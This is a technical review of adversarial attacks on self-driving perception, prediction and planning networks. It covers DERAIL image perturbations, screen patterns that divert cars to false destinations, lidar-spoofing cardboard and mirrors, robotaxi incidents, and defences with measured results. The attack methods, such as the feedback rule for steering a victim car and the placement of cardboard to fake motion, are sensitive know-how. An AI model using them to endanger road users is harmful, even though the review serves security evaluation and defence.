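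The two GTRS versions with the most paths, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, have extra scoring heads that estimate whether each path would cause a collision or leave the road. These heads make their estimates from the same feature map, so they are not independent checks, and an attack that distorts the map can distort the collision estimate too.

The attacker has to get an unsafe path's score above a safe path's. If the safe path scores 4.1 and the unsafe one 3.9, lowering the first score by 0.11 and raising the second by 0.11 makes the planner choose the unsafe path. A small change in the scores can therefore switch the output to a completely different path.

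Bouzidi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for this weakness. Let m be the gap between the two scores, and suppose that a change of size z in the feature map can alter any score by at most L·z. Then a change smaller than m / (2L) cannot switch the paths. They conclude that a larger change is enough to switch them, but this does not follow from the bound, so the evidence for this weakness comes from the experiments.

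### How DERAIL makes an unsafe path win

Their attack, DERAIL, searches for small pixel changes that push the planner's output towards dangerous driving. Picking the highest score is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so during the search the attack replaces it with a weighted average of all candidates. If candidate v has score s_v, its weight is

w_v = exp(β·s_v) / [exp(β·s₁) + exp(β·s₂) + … + exp(β·s_V)]

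where V is the number of candidates. A large β gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring path. Let x_t and y_t be the forward and sideways positions of this average path at time step t, and let Δ_t be the distance covered between steps t and t + 1. The attack maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

- Forward motion: the mean of x_t, minus γ times the sum of |y_t|
- Sideways motion: the mean of |y_t|, plus μ times the largest |y_t|
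- Abrupt braking: minus the mean of Δ_t, plus λ times the sum of the squared changes in Δ_t

The constants γ, μ and λ set the balance within each term. The terms partly conflict, since the first rewards driving far ahead and the third rewards covering little distance. None of them includes the position of another road user, so the attack causes collisions by pushing the car forwards or sideways in scenes where something is already in the way. In a smaller test, removing the forward term reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 63% to 41%, and removing the sideways term reduced the share of its paths that left the road from 41% to 4%.

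DERAIL is a white-box attack, and the attacker must also be able to change the front camera's image before it reaches the planner. Projected gradient descent adjusts the image in 20 rounds, changing each colour value by at most 8 in total on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. Unlike the attacks on trajectory predictors, DERAIL does not require the true future paths.

The group tested DERAIL on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives:

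| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DERAIL | Left the road, no attack | Left the road, DERAIL | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% | 60% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% | 80% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 73% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 40% |

The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of 25.8% to 60.4% for these four planners, but the highest rate in this main comparison is 50.7%. The 60.4% figure is probably a mistake, because it matches the share of GTRS-DP's paths that left the road.

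### Why the success rate is 100%

DERAIL also has a reported success rate of 100% on all four planners, about twice the highest collision rate in the same comparison. The gap comes from the definition of success. NAVSIM gives each planned path a score of the form

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction)

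The first two factors are either 1 or 0, so a collision reduces the whole score to zero. But Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score falls at all. If the attack makes the car brake more sharply and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.88, that counts as a success even if the car hits nothing.

Success is apparently counted per driving log, a recording that contains many scenes, rather than per scene. In a test on a single log, the success rate was always 0% or 100%. A patch of random colours "succeeded" against GTRS-Aug in that test, although the score fell by only 0.01% and the collision rate did not change. Across all the logs, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. A rate of 100% is well above that, but means only that the attack lowered the score in every log. With DiffusionDrive, more than 60% of the attacked paths still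 caused no collision.

### What NAVSIM leaves out

For each scene, NAVSIM gives the planner images recorded at one moment in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh or Singapore. The planner returns a single trajectory. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along it, and NAVSIM compares the result with the recorded traffic, lanes and road edges.

Bouzidi and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation, presumably because the controller corrects the car's motion as it follows the path. But the planner receives only one image and never replans, so the test is open-loop for the planner. The other road users do not react either.

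On the road, replanning would help only if the next image were clean, and an attacker who controls the camera feed could alter that one too. But DERAIL takes one to two seconds to compute the changes for one image, which is too slow for a camera running at 20 frames a second, since 20 to 40 more images arrive in that time. The group therefore also computed a single pattern in advance and added it to every frame. On a smaller set of logs, this gave DiffusionDrive a collision rate of 35%, compared with 44% for changes computed frame by frame. The fixed pattern had much less effect on GTRS-Dense, whose collision rate was 15%, compared with 11% without an attack.

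A fixed pattern has to be computed for the particular network it attacks. Patterns computed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on GTRS, and vice versa. Even within the GTRS family, a pattern computed for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate only from 6.3% to 10.1%.

The group also simulated a patch on the back of the nearest vehicle, 5 m to 10 m ahead. The patch covered half the vehicle's width and half its height in the image. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, while GTRS-DP's rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The group pasted the patches into recorded images instead of printing them. It also optimised each patch on the log used to test it, so a real attacker would have needed a recording of the drive beforehand.

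### Blur, false colours and patterned T-shirts

Three other studies differ from DERAIL in how much the attacker knows and in whether the car moves in response. Sahu and colleagues disturbed the cameras of simulated cars without access to the driving network. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked recorded videos with full access to the network. Their article appeared in a journal in 2024 and went online in April 2026. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put patterns on the clothes of simulated pedestrians.

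| Study | What the attacker changes | Knowledge of the target | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Camera images, by blur, coloured strips or false objects | None, and no queries | Closed loop, one 1,130 m route | Driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 in the worst case |
| Zhang, Keung and colleagues | Every pixel, by at most 2 or 5 on a 255-point scale | Full | Open loop, 14 short videos | Average errors of 3.5° to 29° in steering and 11 to 22 km/h in speed |
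| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | The T-shirts of two pedestrians | Camera set-up, but not the network | Closed loop, simulated streets | Full stops in up to 50% of runs |

The attacker with the least knowledge did some of the worst damage, largely because the disturbance was strong. Sahu and colleagues simulated a published attack that uses sound to shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. They tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. When the blur affected every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When it affected every eleventh frame, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70. Both networks received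 correct data from their other sensors throughout, but this did not make up for the blurred images.

The results for the subtler attacks are erratic. Severe electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26 when it affected every frame. The car drove perfectly when every fourth frame was affected, but scored 21.6, equivalent to three collisions with vehicles, when only every eleventh frame was. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine runs under interference but 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The study reports one driving score for each setting and doesn't show how much scores varied between repeated runs. A single collision takes 40 points off a perfect score, so chance events in traffic could explain many of these differences. The collapse under continuous blur is much clearer. AD² is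 a detector that the group built to recognise the three disturbances.

UniAda attacks three networks that output steering and acceleration directly, and computes one pattern for a whole video of 15 to 66 images. At each step, it gives more weight to whichever of the two outputs it has disturbed less so far. The average steering error was 29.2° and 25.6° for two closely related networks, but only 3.5° for the third. Since the car in a recording does not respond to the attack, these errors do not show whether it would have left the road. UniAda also computes each pattern for a specific video, which an attacker on the road would not have in advance.

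The pedestrian attack is meant to make the car stop for a sign that isn't there. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape. They altered it until the YOLOv5 detector recognised it as a stop sign, while a second term in the optimisation kept it looking like a flower. They hoped the pattern would also work on the driving network, which they had not used to design it. The simulated car stopped when they put the pattern on a signpost. The pattern was too small when printed on one pedestrian's T-shirt, and the car never stopped in ten runs.

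The group then split the flower between two pedestrians, one standing slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. The car did not stop when the pedestrians stood still, but it stopped in up to half the runs when they walked beside the road at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer. This matches the earlier finding on stop signs, where an error changed the car's behaviour only if it lasted and occurred at the right distance. The attack also requires a car moving at walking pace and two people who hold their positions relative to its camera.

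### A wrong destination without a crash

All these studies examine attacks that cause a collision, an unnecessary stop or a sudden error. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examines an attack that makes a car drive normally to the wrong place. In this attack, called JackZebra, a vehicle with a large screen on its rear stays about 12 m ahead of the victim car and shows patterns that make the victim steer slightly left, slightly right or straight on. The attack could harm passengers by taking them somewhere the attacker has chosen.

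The group prepared five patterns in advance, for steering angles of −18°, −6°, 0°, 6° and 18°, with negative angles to the left. While it optimised each pattern, it also searched for changes to the background and the navigation signals that would weaken the effect, so that the pattern would work under poor conditions. On the road, the attacker's rear camera estimates the victim's sideways offset from the attacker's route and its heading error. The software then calculates

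steering correction = −k₁ × (sideways offset) − k₂ × (heading error)

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed constants, and the screen shows the pattern closest to that correction. In one simulated drive, the victim was due to turn left at a junction and began to drift that way. The screen switched to the pattern for 6° right, and the victim went straight on.

The attacker needs the parameters of the victim's network or of a similar one, but not its planned route or live outputs. The group tested two networks in CARLA: SimLingo, which combines vision and language, and the smaller TCP. It chose 13 ordinary routes and gave each three false destinations, one to three junctions away. An attack succeeded if the victim came within 6 m of the false destination before a time limit. For each network, 34 of 39 attacks succeeded, including 10 of the 13 with destinations three junctions away.

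Measures of safe driving would hardly detect the attack. The diverted cars ran no red lights and braked hard about 44 times per drive on average, compared with 97 times when the same car drove the same route without an attacker. They broke the rules at two of five stop signs, where they stopped behind the attacker's vehicle but not again at the line. A score that includes route completion would show that the cars had not finished their routes, but not that an attacker had led them elsewhere.

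The main results lack a control in which the attacker's vehicle took the false route with its screen off. A learned planner may tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway, so it is unclear how much of the diversion the patterns caused. The attack also depends on visibility. On one route, it failed to complete the diversion in three of 14 combinations of weather and light: heavy rain at noon, heavy rain at sunset, and a cloudy sunset when reflections changed the screen's colours.

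The group ran what it calls a real-world test indoors with a Donkey Car, a small model car. A computer running TCP received the car's camera images over Wi-Fi and sent back steering commands. A second model car drove ahead, carrying a phone that displayed the attack patterns. The victim car was instructed to go straight, and with no pattern showing it steered within about 1.4° of straight on average. In the first of two rooms, the left pattern changed the average to 20.5° left and the right pattern changed it to 13.1° right. In the second room, the right pattern changed it to 10° right. The test shows that a screen can steer a real camera-driven vehicle for several seconds, but the car had no route or destination, so the test did not include a diversion.

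### Planning or perception?

These are all attacks on perception if we classify them by what the attacker changes, because each one alters the images. That classification fits the pedestrian study well, because the flower is meant to register as a stop sign, and stopping for a stop sign is correct planning. It also fits the blurred cameras.

It fits DERAIL less well. For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues ran an attack that distorted the image features as much as possible within the same pixel limit, without aiming at any particular path. Under this attack, DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%, whereas DERAIL raised it to 38.4%. The comparison attack did affect the GTRS planners, so large feature errors are not always harmless. But with DiffusionDrive, the amount of distortion mattered much less than whether it favoured an unsafe path. JackZebra's patterns likewise target a steering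 angle, without needing the car to misidentify anything.

If a modular car stops beside some bins, an engineer can rerun the scene with a correct list of objects to find out whether perception or planning was at fault. This test does not work on an end-to-end planner, which does not take such a list as input. Some of these networks are also trained to detect other road users, so a tester could check whether the detections stay correct while the path becomes unsafe. Bouzidi and colleagues do not report such a test. Even correct detections would be weak evidence that planning was at fault, because the network may not base its path on them.

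This makes it hard to set separate requirements for perception and planning. The network could meet a perception requirement, such as locating vehicles to within 0.3 m, and still output a path that hits one of them. A requirement that planning be safe whenever perception is correct can't be tested unless someone can supply the correct perception. It is also harder to argue that planning will compensate for perception errors, because the features that contain the error also determine the response to it.

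The engineer can instead set a requirement for the whole network, from image to path, and state which image changes it must withstand. It then helps to divide the attacks by how they reach the network. DERAIL's pixel changes and UniAda's pattern require access to the camera data, so securing the link between camera and computer can meet part of the requirement. Securing that link does not stop attacks that use a screen or a T-shirt, because the camera records those objects correctly.

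## Real cars: staged tests and incidents in service

JackZebra's developers used a model car for their physical test, and Wan and colleagues drove their Lincoln manually to record data. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked the prediction software of a full-size test car by placing objects beside a road. They claimed that this was the first physical attack on trajectory prediction.

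The attacker puts two pieces of cardboard near a parked car. When the victim car approaches, its lidar picks up extra points from the cardboard, and the detector draws the box around the parked car slightly out of place or at the wrong angle. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car will pull out, and the planner brakes or steers to avoid it.

Unlike the earlier attacks on prediction, this one doesn't require the attacker to drive a precise path. The correct forecast is also clear, because the parked car never moves. But the attack starts with a perception error, so better perception could prevent it. In these tests, the predictor enlarged that error, which is usually less than a metre and the sort of mistake that designers expect later modules to absorb.

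### Why one shifted position can be enough

Suppose a predictor receives a parked car's position twice a second and extrapolates from the last two positions. The car has been at 0 m for two seconds, and then one bad detection puts it 0.8 m towards the road. It now appears to be moving at 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 m/s, so its predicted position three seconds ahead is 0.8 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.6 m, on the far side of the victim's lane. If the same error had occurred a second earlier, the last two positions would both be 0 m and the car would appear stationary.

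Learned predictors are more complicated, but Lou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. Both predictors used five past states of the parked car. They altered one state at a time to bring the forecast closer to the victim's planned path, and added random noise to the other four. Without an attack, AgentFormer's forecast was on average 6.3 m from the planned path. Altering one of the three oldest states reduced this distance only to 5.8 m or 5.9 m, altering the fourth reduced it to 5.0 m, and altering the latest reduced it to 3.9 m. With Trajectron++, altering the latest state reduced the distance to 2.7 m.

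Gibson and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to the latest state in both networks. This sensitivity helps the attacker deal with the victim's unknown speed. A faster car scans the parked vehicle from different places as it approaches, so its history of detections changes. But at a given spot on the road, its lidar scan is much the same at any speed. The group therefore designs the attack for one spot, called the attack point.

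### Finding where to put the cardboard

The attacker needs copies of the victim's detector, tracker and predictor, but no live data from the victim. To record the scene, the attacker drives past the parked car beforehand in a vehicle with a lidar.

Searching every possible placement would take too long, so the method first simulates a small sample of object arrangements around the parked car and records how each one changes the car's detected position and heading. When the group tried 500 placements in each of 100 nuScenes scenes, most detected positions shifted by no more than 1 m in either direction. The heading errors fell into clusters, including one in which the car appeared to face backwards.

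In its first stage, the method ignores the objects and searches for a useful error in the latest state. It looks for changes in position and heading (δx, δy, δh) that minimise

L = (distance between the parked car's forecast and the victim's planned path) + (difference between this error and the nearest error in the sample)

The first term moves the forecast into the victim's path, and the second favours errors that real objects can produce. The method averages L over a range of victim speeds and keeps only errors for which the forecast and the planned path would make the two cars collide.

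The second stage finds objects that produce these errors. For each error, the method picks the sampled placement whose effect was most similar, measured by a weighted sum of the differences in x, y and heading. It then tries small adjustments to that placement, within 10 cm in the nuScenes tests.

With a limit of 2,000 queries to the victim's software, the attack had a "collision rate" of 63% on nuScenes, meaning that the parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path in 63% of cases. The rate does not count actual crashes. The attack did better with 400 queries than simple trial and error did with 2,000. With 100 queries, it changed more than half of 400 planned paths by at least 2 m along the road or 1 m sideways. Placements computed for Trajectron++ were less effective against AgentFormer, with a collision rate of at most 31%.

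### Tests with a parked Tesla

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues parked a Tesla Model 3 and mounted two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on tripods near it. They computed the positions from a drive at 5 km/h, then drove their test car past at 5 or 10 km/h. They counted a trial as a success if the attack moved the test car's planned path by more than 1 m on average.

| Cardboard | Test drive | Successful trials |
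|---|---|---|
| Computed positions, Tesla on the left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Computed positions, Tesla on the left | 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Computed positions, Tesla on the right | 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Computed positions, Tesla on the right | 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Positions found by trial and error, Tesla on the left | 5 and 10 km/h | 3 of 5 at each speed |
| Random positions | Tesla on either side | 0 of 5 on each side |
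| Computed positions, then turned by up to 30° | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Computed positions, then moved by 0.1 m | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Computed positions, then moved by 0.3 m | 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |
| Computed positions | 5 km/h, car 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
| Computed positions | 5 km/h, car 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of the 20 main trials. If these were independent samples, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. All 20 used the same test car and the same parked car, so they are weak evidence about other vehicles. The failures with cardboard at random positions near the parked car show that the computed placement mattered.

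The cardboard had to be placed to within about 10 cm, roughly the size of the cells into which the detector divides the lidar data. An attacker can easily do this with a tape measure but has less control over the victim's position in its lane. A sideways difference of 1 m cut the success rate to about half.

Like the Lincoln test, this experiment was open-loop. The group recorded each drive and then ran the driving software on the recording, so the "emergency brake" in its results is a path the software planned, and the car did not brake. The software detected objects with lidar alone. A camera might have shown that the Tesla had not moved, although the group suggests that an attacker could shape and colour the objects to mislead both sensors.

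The low speeds also make the danger hard to judge. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 10 km/h stops in half a second and travels about 0.6 m. At 50 km/h, the same half-second of braking would slow it only to about 39 km/h. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades after the attack point, because the false position becomes part of the history and a new detection takes its place. The victim may then drive on normally. Their result is strong evidence that ordinary objects can mislead a predictor at a chosen moment, but it does not show how long a real car would keep braking.

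### A car that braked for a reflection

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make a real car stop for a vehicle that did not exist. The mirrors, placed at a corner, reflected the lidar's pulses onto another surface and back. A lidar calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it recorded points behind the mirrors, where there was nothing. With six mirror tiles, Autoware classified these points as a vehicle with 74% confidence. Autoware then drove a Kia Soul towards the corner at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board, and in each successful attack the planner commanded a stop for the false vehicle. At one mirror angle the false vehicle appeared only a few metres away, and the car braked very abruptly. The study's rear-end collision, in which a following car failed to brake in time, happened only in the CARLA simulator. The planner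 responded correctly to the object it received, so this was a perception attack with consequences for planning.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Robotaxis in public service also stop when they could have continued. Such an incident would support the PlanFuzz findings only if there were evidence that someone caused the stop deliberately and that the planner stopped despite having correct information about a clear road.

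In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which then stopped in the street. They were protesting against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). Mission Local (2023) followed the group, Safe Street Rebel, on an evening when it stopped three cars. The group had stopped about ten on its best night that week. The activists tried to choose cars without passengers, but once approached an occupied car by mistake.

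The activists said company crews could arrive within ten minutes. KION, a local broadcaster, reported that a disabled car stayed in place until a technician came to reset it. This suggests that remote staff could not get the cars moving again, although neither account describes what the staff tried.

Nobody has established why the cars stopped. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said they did not work that way and called the protest vandalism. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when KQED asked why cones could disable their cars. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have detected that something was touching the car.

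Stopping is reasonable in any of these cases. A human driver with a cone on the bonnet would also stop, then get out and remove it. The protest shows that people are willing to disable robotaxis and need only a traffic cone to do it, which makes Wan and colleagues' attacker more plausible. But the activists had to touch each car, and the cone was a real obstruction, whereas PlanFuzz's cardboard boxes stopped the planner from a distance while the lane was empty.

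### A power cut and a queue for remote help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed. The slow responses sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups.

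Waymo's account omits how long individual cars waited, how many requests they made and how many staff were available. Waymo was also explaining the behavior of its own cars, though its explanation is consistent with the videos. Neither Waymo nor Bloomberg Government mentions deliberate interference with the cars.

The confirmation request is the kind of cautious rule that PlanFuzz is designed to find. Waymo introduced it during its early deployment and said it had worked in smaller outages. The updated software was meant to give the cars information about regional outages so they could proceed more decisively.

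Remote assistance can turn a permanent stop into a short delay, but only if staff have time to respond. Suppose c staff each need τ minutes to handle a request, so that together they can handle c / τ requests a minute. If λ requests arrive each minute and λ is larger than c / τ, the number waiting after t minutes is

(λ − c / τ) × t

If 20 staff each need half a minute per request, they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up and cars rarely wait long. At 60 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last in line will wait another five. Each stopped car may also delay the traffic behind it.

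Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that stopped robotaxis also blocked each other during the power cut, and that staff might have to move particular cars first to clear the street. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Cheng and colleagues had found similar deadlocks in simulation, though their cars were waiting for one another to cross rather than for a person to answer.

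In the PlanFuzz simulation, the Autoware car stood beside two boxes for half an hour because nobody was there to help it. With remote assistance, such a stop might last only a minute or two, so an attacker would have to stop many cars at once, or keep stopping the same one, to cause the same disruption. The power cut shows that a fleet can need more help than its remote staff can give, but that took a failure affecting nearly a third of the city.

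### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

Remote staff had no chance to help in the most serious of the three incidents. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a legal report and a technical report that Cruise commissioned. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

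| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 s | The robotaxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and continues to accelerate |
| −4.8 s | Its forecasts show that the Nissan and the pedestrian could collide, but the software does not consider this possibility |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
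| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi pulled over to reach what developers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor collision, since a car in a traffic lane might be hit again. But the robotaxi had classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian.

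The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car misjudged the pedestrian's location, its own location, and which part of the car had hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Fortune (2024) also reported that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car stopped early only because one wheel was slipping against the trapped pedestrian, which led the software to restrict the car's operation. It might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

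The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could not have intervened in time, because the robotaxi started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission before moving, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit someone. Waiting another minute in the traffic lane would have carried some risk, but much less than moving with a person underneath.

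California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The department said in its order that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it. The legal report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission, mainly covers what the company told regulators and does not assess the safety of its cars.

The published reports attribute the crash to the Nissan's driver and to the robotaxi's errors, and nobody has suggested that anyone tried to mislead the software. The case is relevant to attacks because an attacker who makes a car stop may also trigger whatever the car does next. If that fallback relies on the same mistaken picture of the scene, it can make the result worse. The crash also shows a limit of prediction, because the software did not check its forecasts for collisions between other road users.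 Those forecasts contained a warning almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

### Recognising an attack in service

None of these three incidents is a confirmed adversarial-trajectory attack on a robotaxi fleet. The cone protest was deliberate but relied on physical contact, while the power cut and the Cruise crash exposed weaknesses but involved no attacker. The evidence that someone can stop a car by exploiting its planning rules still comes from PlanFuzz's code tests and simulations.

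Bystanders would find it difficult to recognise an adversarial trajectory. In the attack on recorded traffic that caused a false lane-change prediction, the neighbouring car never left its lane. A witness to such an attack would see a robotaxi brake for no apparent reason, and the passenger might report a software fault.

An investigator could learn more from the car's logs if they contained the detected objects, their forecast paths and the planned path at each moment, along with the raw sensor data. The investigator could first check the neighbouring vehicle's recorded positions against the sensor data to rule out a detection error, then rerun the predictor with a smoothed version of that vehicle's path. If the falsely predicted lane change disappeared, the vehicle's small movements had caused it. This would still not prove intent, because human drivers drift too. The evidence of intent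 would be stronger if the same vehicle repeatedly caused the same error, or if its path matched one computed to mislead that predictor.

Of the three, only the Cruise crash has detailed public data of this kind, and the data became public after a serious injury and a suspended permit. Companies rarely have a reason to publish logs of a brief, unexplained stop.

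## Defences: measured gains, certificates and safety checks

Smoothing a vehicle's path was one of the first defences researchers tried. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial paths changed acceleration more often than most ordinary paths, and they built several defences on that difference. They added random shifts to some training paths so that the predictor would also learn from uneven motion, and they smoothed paths with a simple filter before prediction. They also wrote a detector that flags paths whose acceleration varies too much over time.

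The table gives the average changes in error on Apolloscape. The attacker knew which defence was in use and computed the paths to get past it.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on ordinary paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted training paths, plus smoothing in training and in use | 26% lower | 11% higher |
| Smoothing every path, in use only | 13% lower | 28% higher |
| Smoothing only flagged paths, in use only | 12% lower | 6% higher |

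Smoothing every path during use makes predictions less accurate because the predictor learned from unsmoothed paths. Even the best of these results leaves much of the attack's effect. An attack on a single forecast had raised ADE on this dataset by 239%, which would turn an ordinary error of 1 m into about 3.4 m. A 26% cut would bring that down to about 2.5 m.

### A false alarm every 11 seconds

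The detector judged three seconds of motion at a time, catching 88% of adversarial paths and wrongly flagging 27% of ordinary ones. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so the detector would raise 0.27 × 1,200 = 324 false alarms an hour for each vehicle it tracks, or one every 11 seconds. With ten vehicles in view, it would raise nearly one a second. The true rate would vary with the traffic, because turning or stopping cars change their acceleration more than cruising cars do.

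If one window in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, the detector would raise on average about 2,700 false alarms and 0.88 correct ones per 10,000 windows, so only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. If it smooths the flagged path and then predicts as usual, a false alarm slightly reduces accuracy, and the 6% in the table already includes that loss. If it brakes, the false alarm causes a denial of service without any attacker. To limit false braking to once an hour with ten vehicles in view, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one window in 12,000. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, a small fraction of ordinary paths look just like adversarial ones, so no threshold could separate the two completely.

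An attacker can also avoid uneven acceleration. SA-Attack, which simulated a car steering smoothly along a misleading path, would probably be harder for this detector to catch.

### Training the predictor on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the learning process. At each step, the developer's software searches for the change to a history that most increases the current model's error. It then adjusts the model to predict correctly from the altered history. In symbols, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

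minimise over θ: the maximum, over all changes δ no larger than ε, of error(θ, history + δ)

Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it adds a lot of computation to training and may not protect against attacks with a different goal. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried it on nuScenes and found that the simplest version also raised AgentFormer's error on ordinary paths by 35%.

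One cause was that AgentFormer draws random numbers inside the network to produce several possible futures. This randomness blurred the gradient used to search for attacks, so training used weak ones. The group replaced the random draw with its most likely value during the search. It also trained on unaltered histories alongside the altered ones, penalised the network if its internal description of a scene changed much under attack, and added realistic paths generated with a bicycle model.

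The table gives AgentFormer's ADE in metres, scored on the best of five forecasts. The first column of errors is for the versions trained against shifts of up to 0.5 m.

| Training | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Shifted paths and smoothing, as in the 2022 defence | 2.17 | 4.14 | 6.62 |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
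| Full method | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

Against 0.5 m shifts, the full method reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the ordinary error by about 3%. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, adversarial training with the stronger search alone cut the error under attack from 6.86 m to 3.88 m, but raised the ordinary error from 2.05 m to 2.61 m. The other additions mainly reversed that increase, bringing the ordinary error back to 2.14 m. They reduced the error under attack only slightly further, to 3.69 m.

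These attacks limited the size of each shift but not acceleration or curvature, so the errors of 5 m and 8.6 m are larger than a driver could be expected to cause. The group also connected AgentFormer to a planner. Under attack, the standard version led to ten collisions and the retrained version to none. However, the retrained version had trained on a shorter version of the kind of search used to test it, so a different search might still find paths that mislead it.

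### Averaging over noisy histories

Randomised smoothing protects an existing predictor and does not require retraining. It adds noise to the input on purpose:

1. Take the observed history of a road user.
2. Add a random shift to each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Run the predictor on the shifted history.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, with new random shifts each time.
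5. Combine the forecasts, for example by taking the mean or the median of each predicted coordinate.

An adversarial history depends on a precise arrangement of small shifts, which random shifts of a similar size can disturb. Suppose a predictor makes 20 forecasts, each from a copy of the history with different random shifts added. If five forecasts show a false lane change ending 3 m to the left and the other 15 go straight on, the mean forecast ends 0.75 m to the left and the median forecast goes straight on.

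In March 2026, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested this defence on Trajectron++ and a newer predictor called ADAPT, taking the mean of 20 forecasts. Their attack altered the vehicle's controls, in left turns from a driving simulator and in recordings of German roundabouts. They tried two kinds of noise. One shifts the positions directly, and the other changes the accelerations and steering from which a vehicle model then derives a new path. For each predictor they identified one setting, with σ = 0.25 m, that reduced the error under every attack:

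| Predictor and traffic | Noise added to | ADE without attack, before → after | ADE under the 1 m attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

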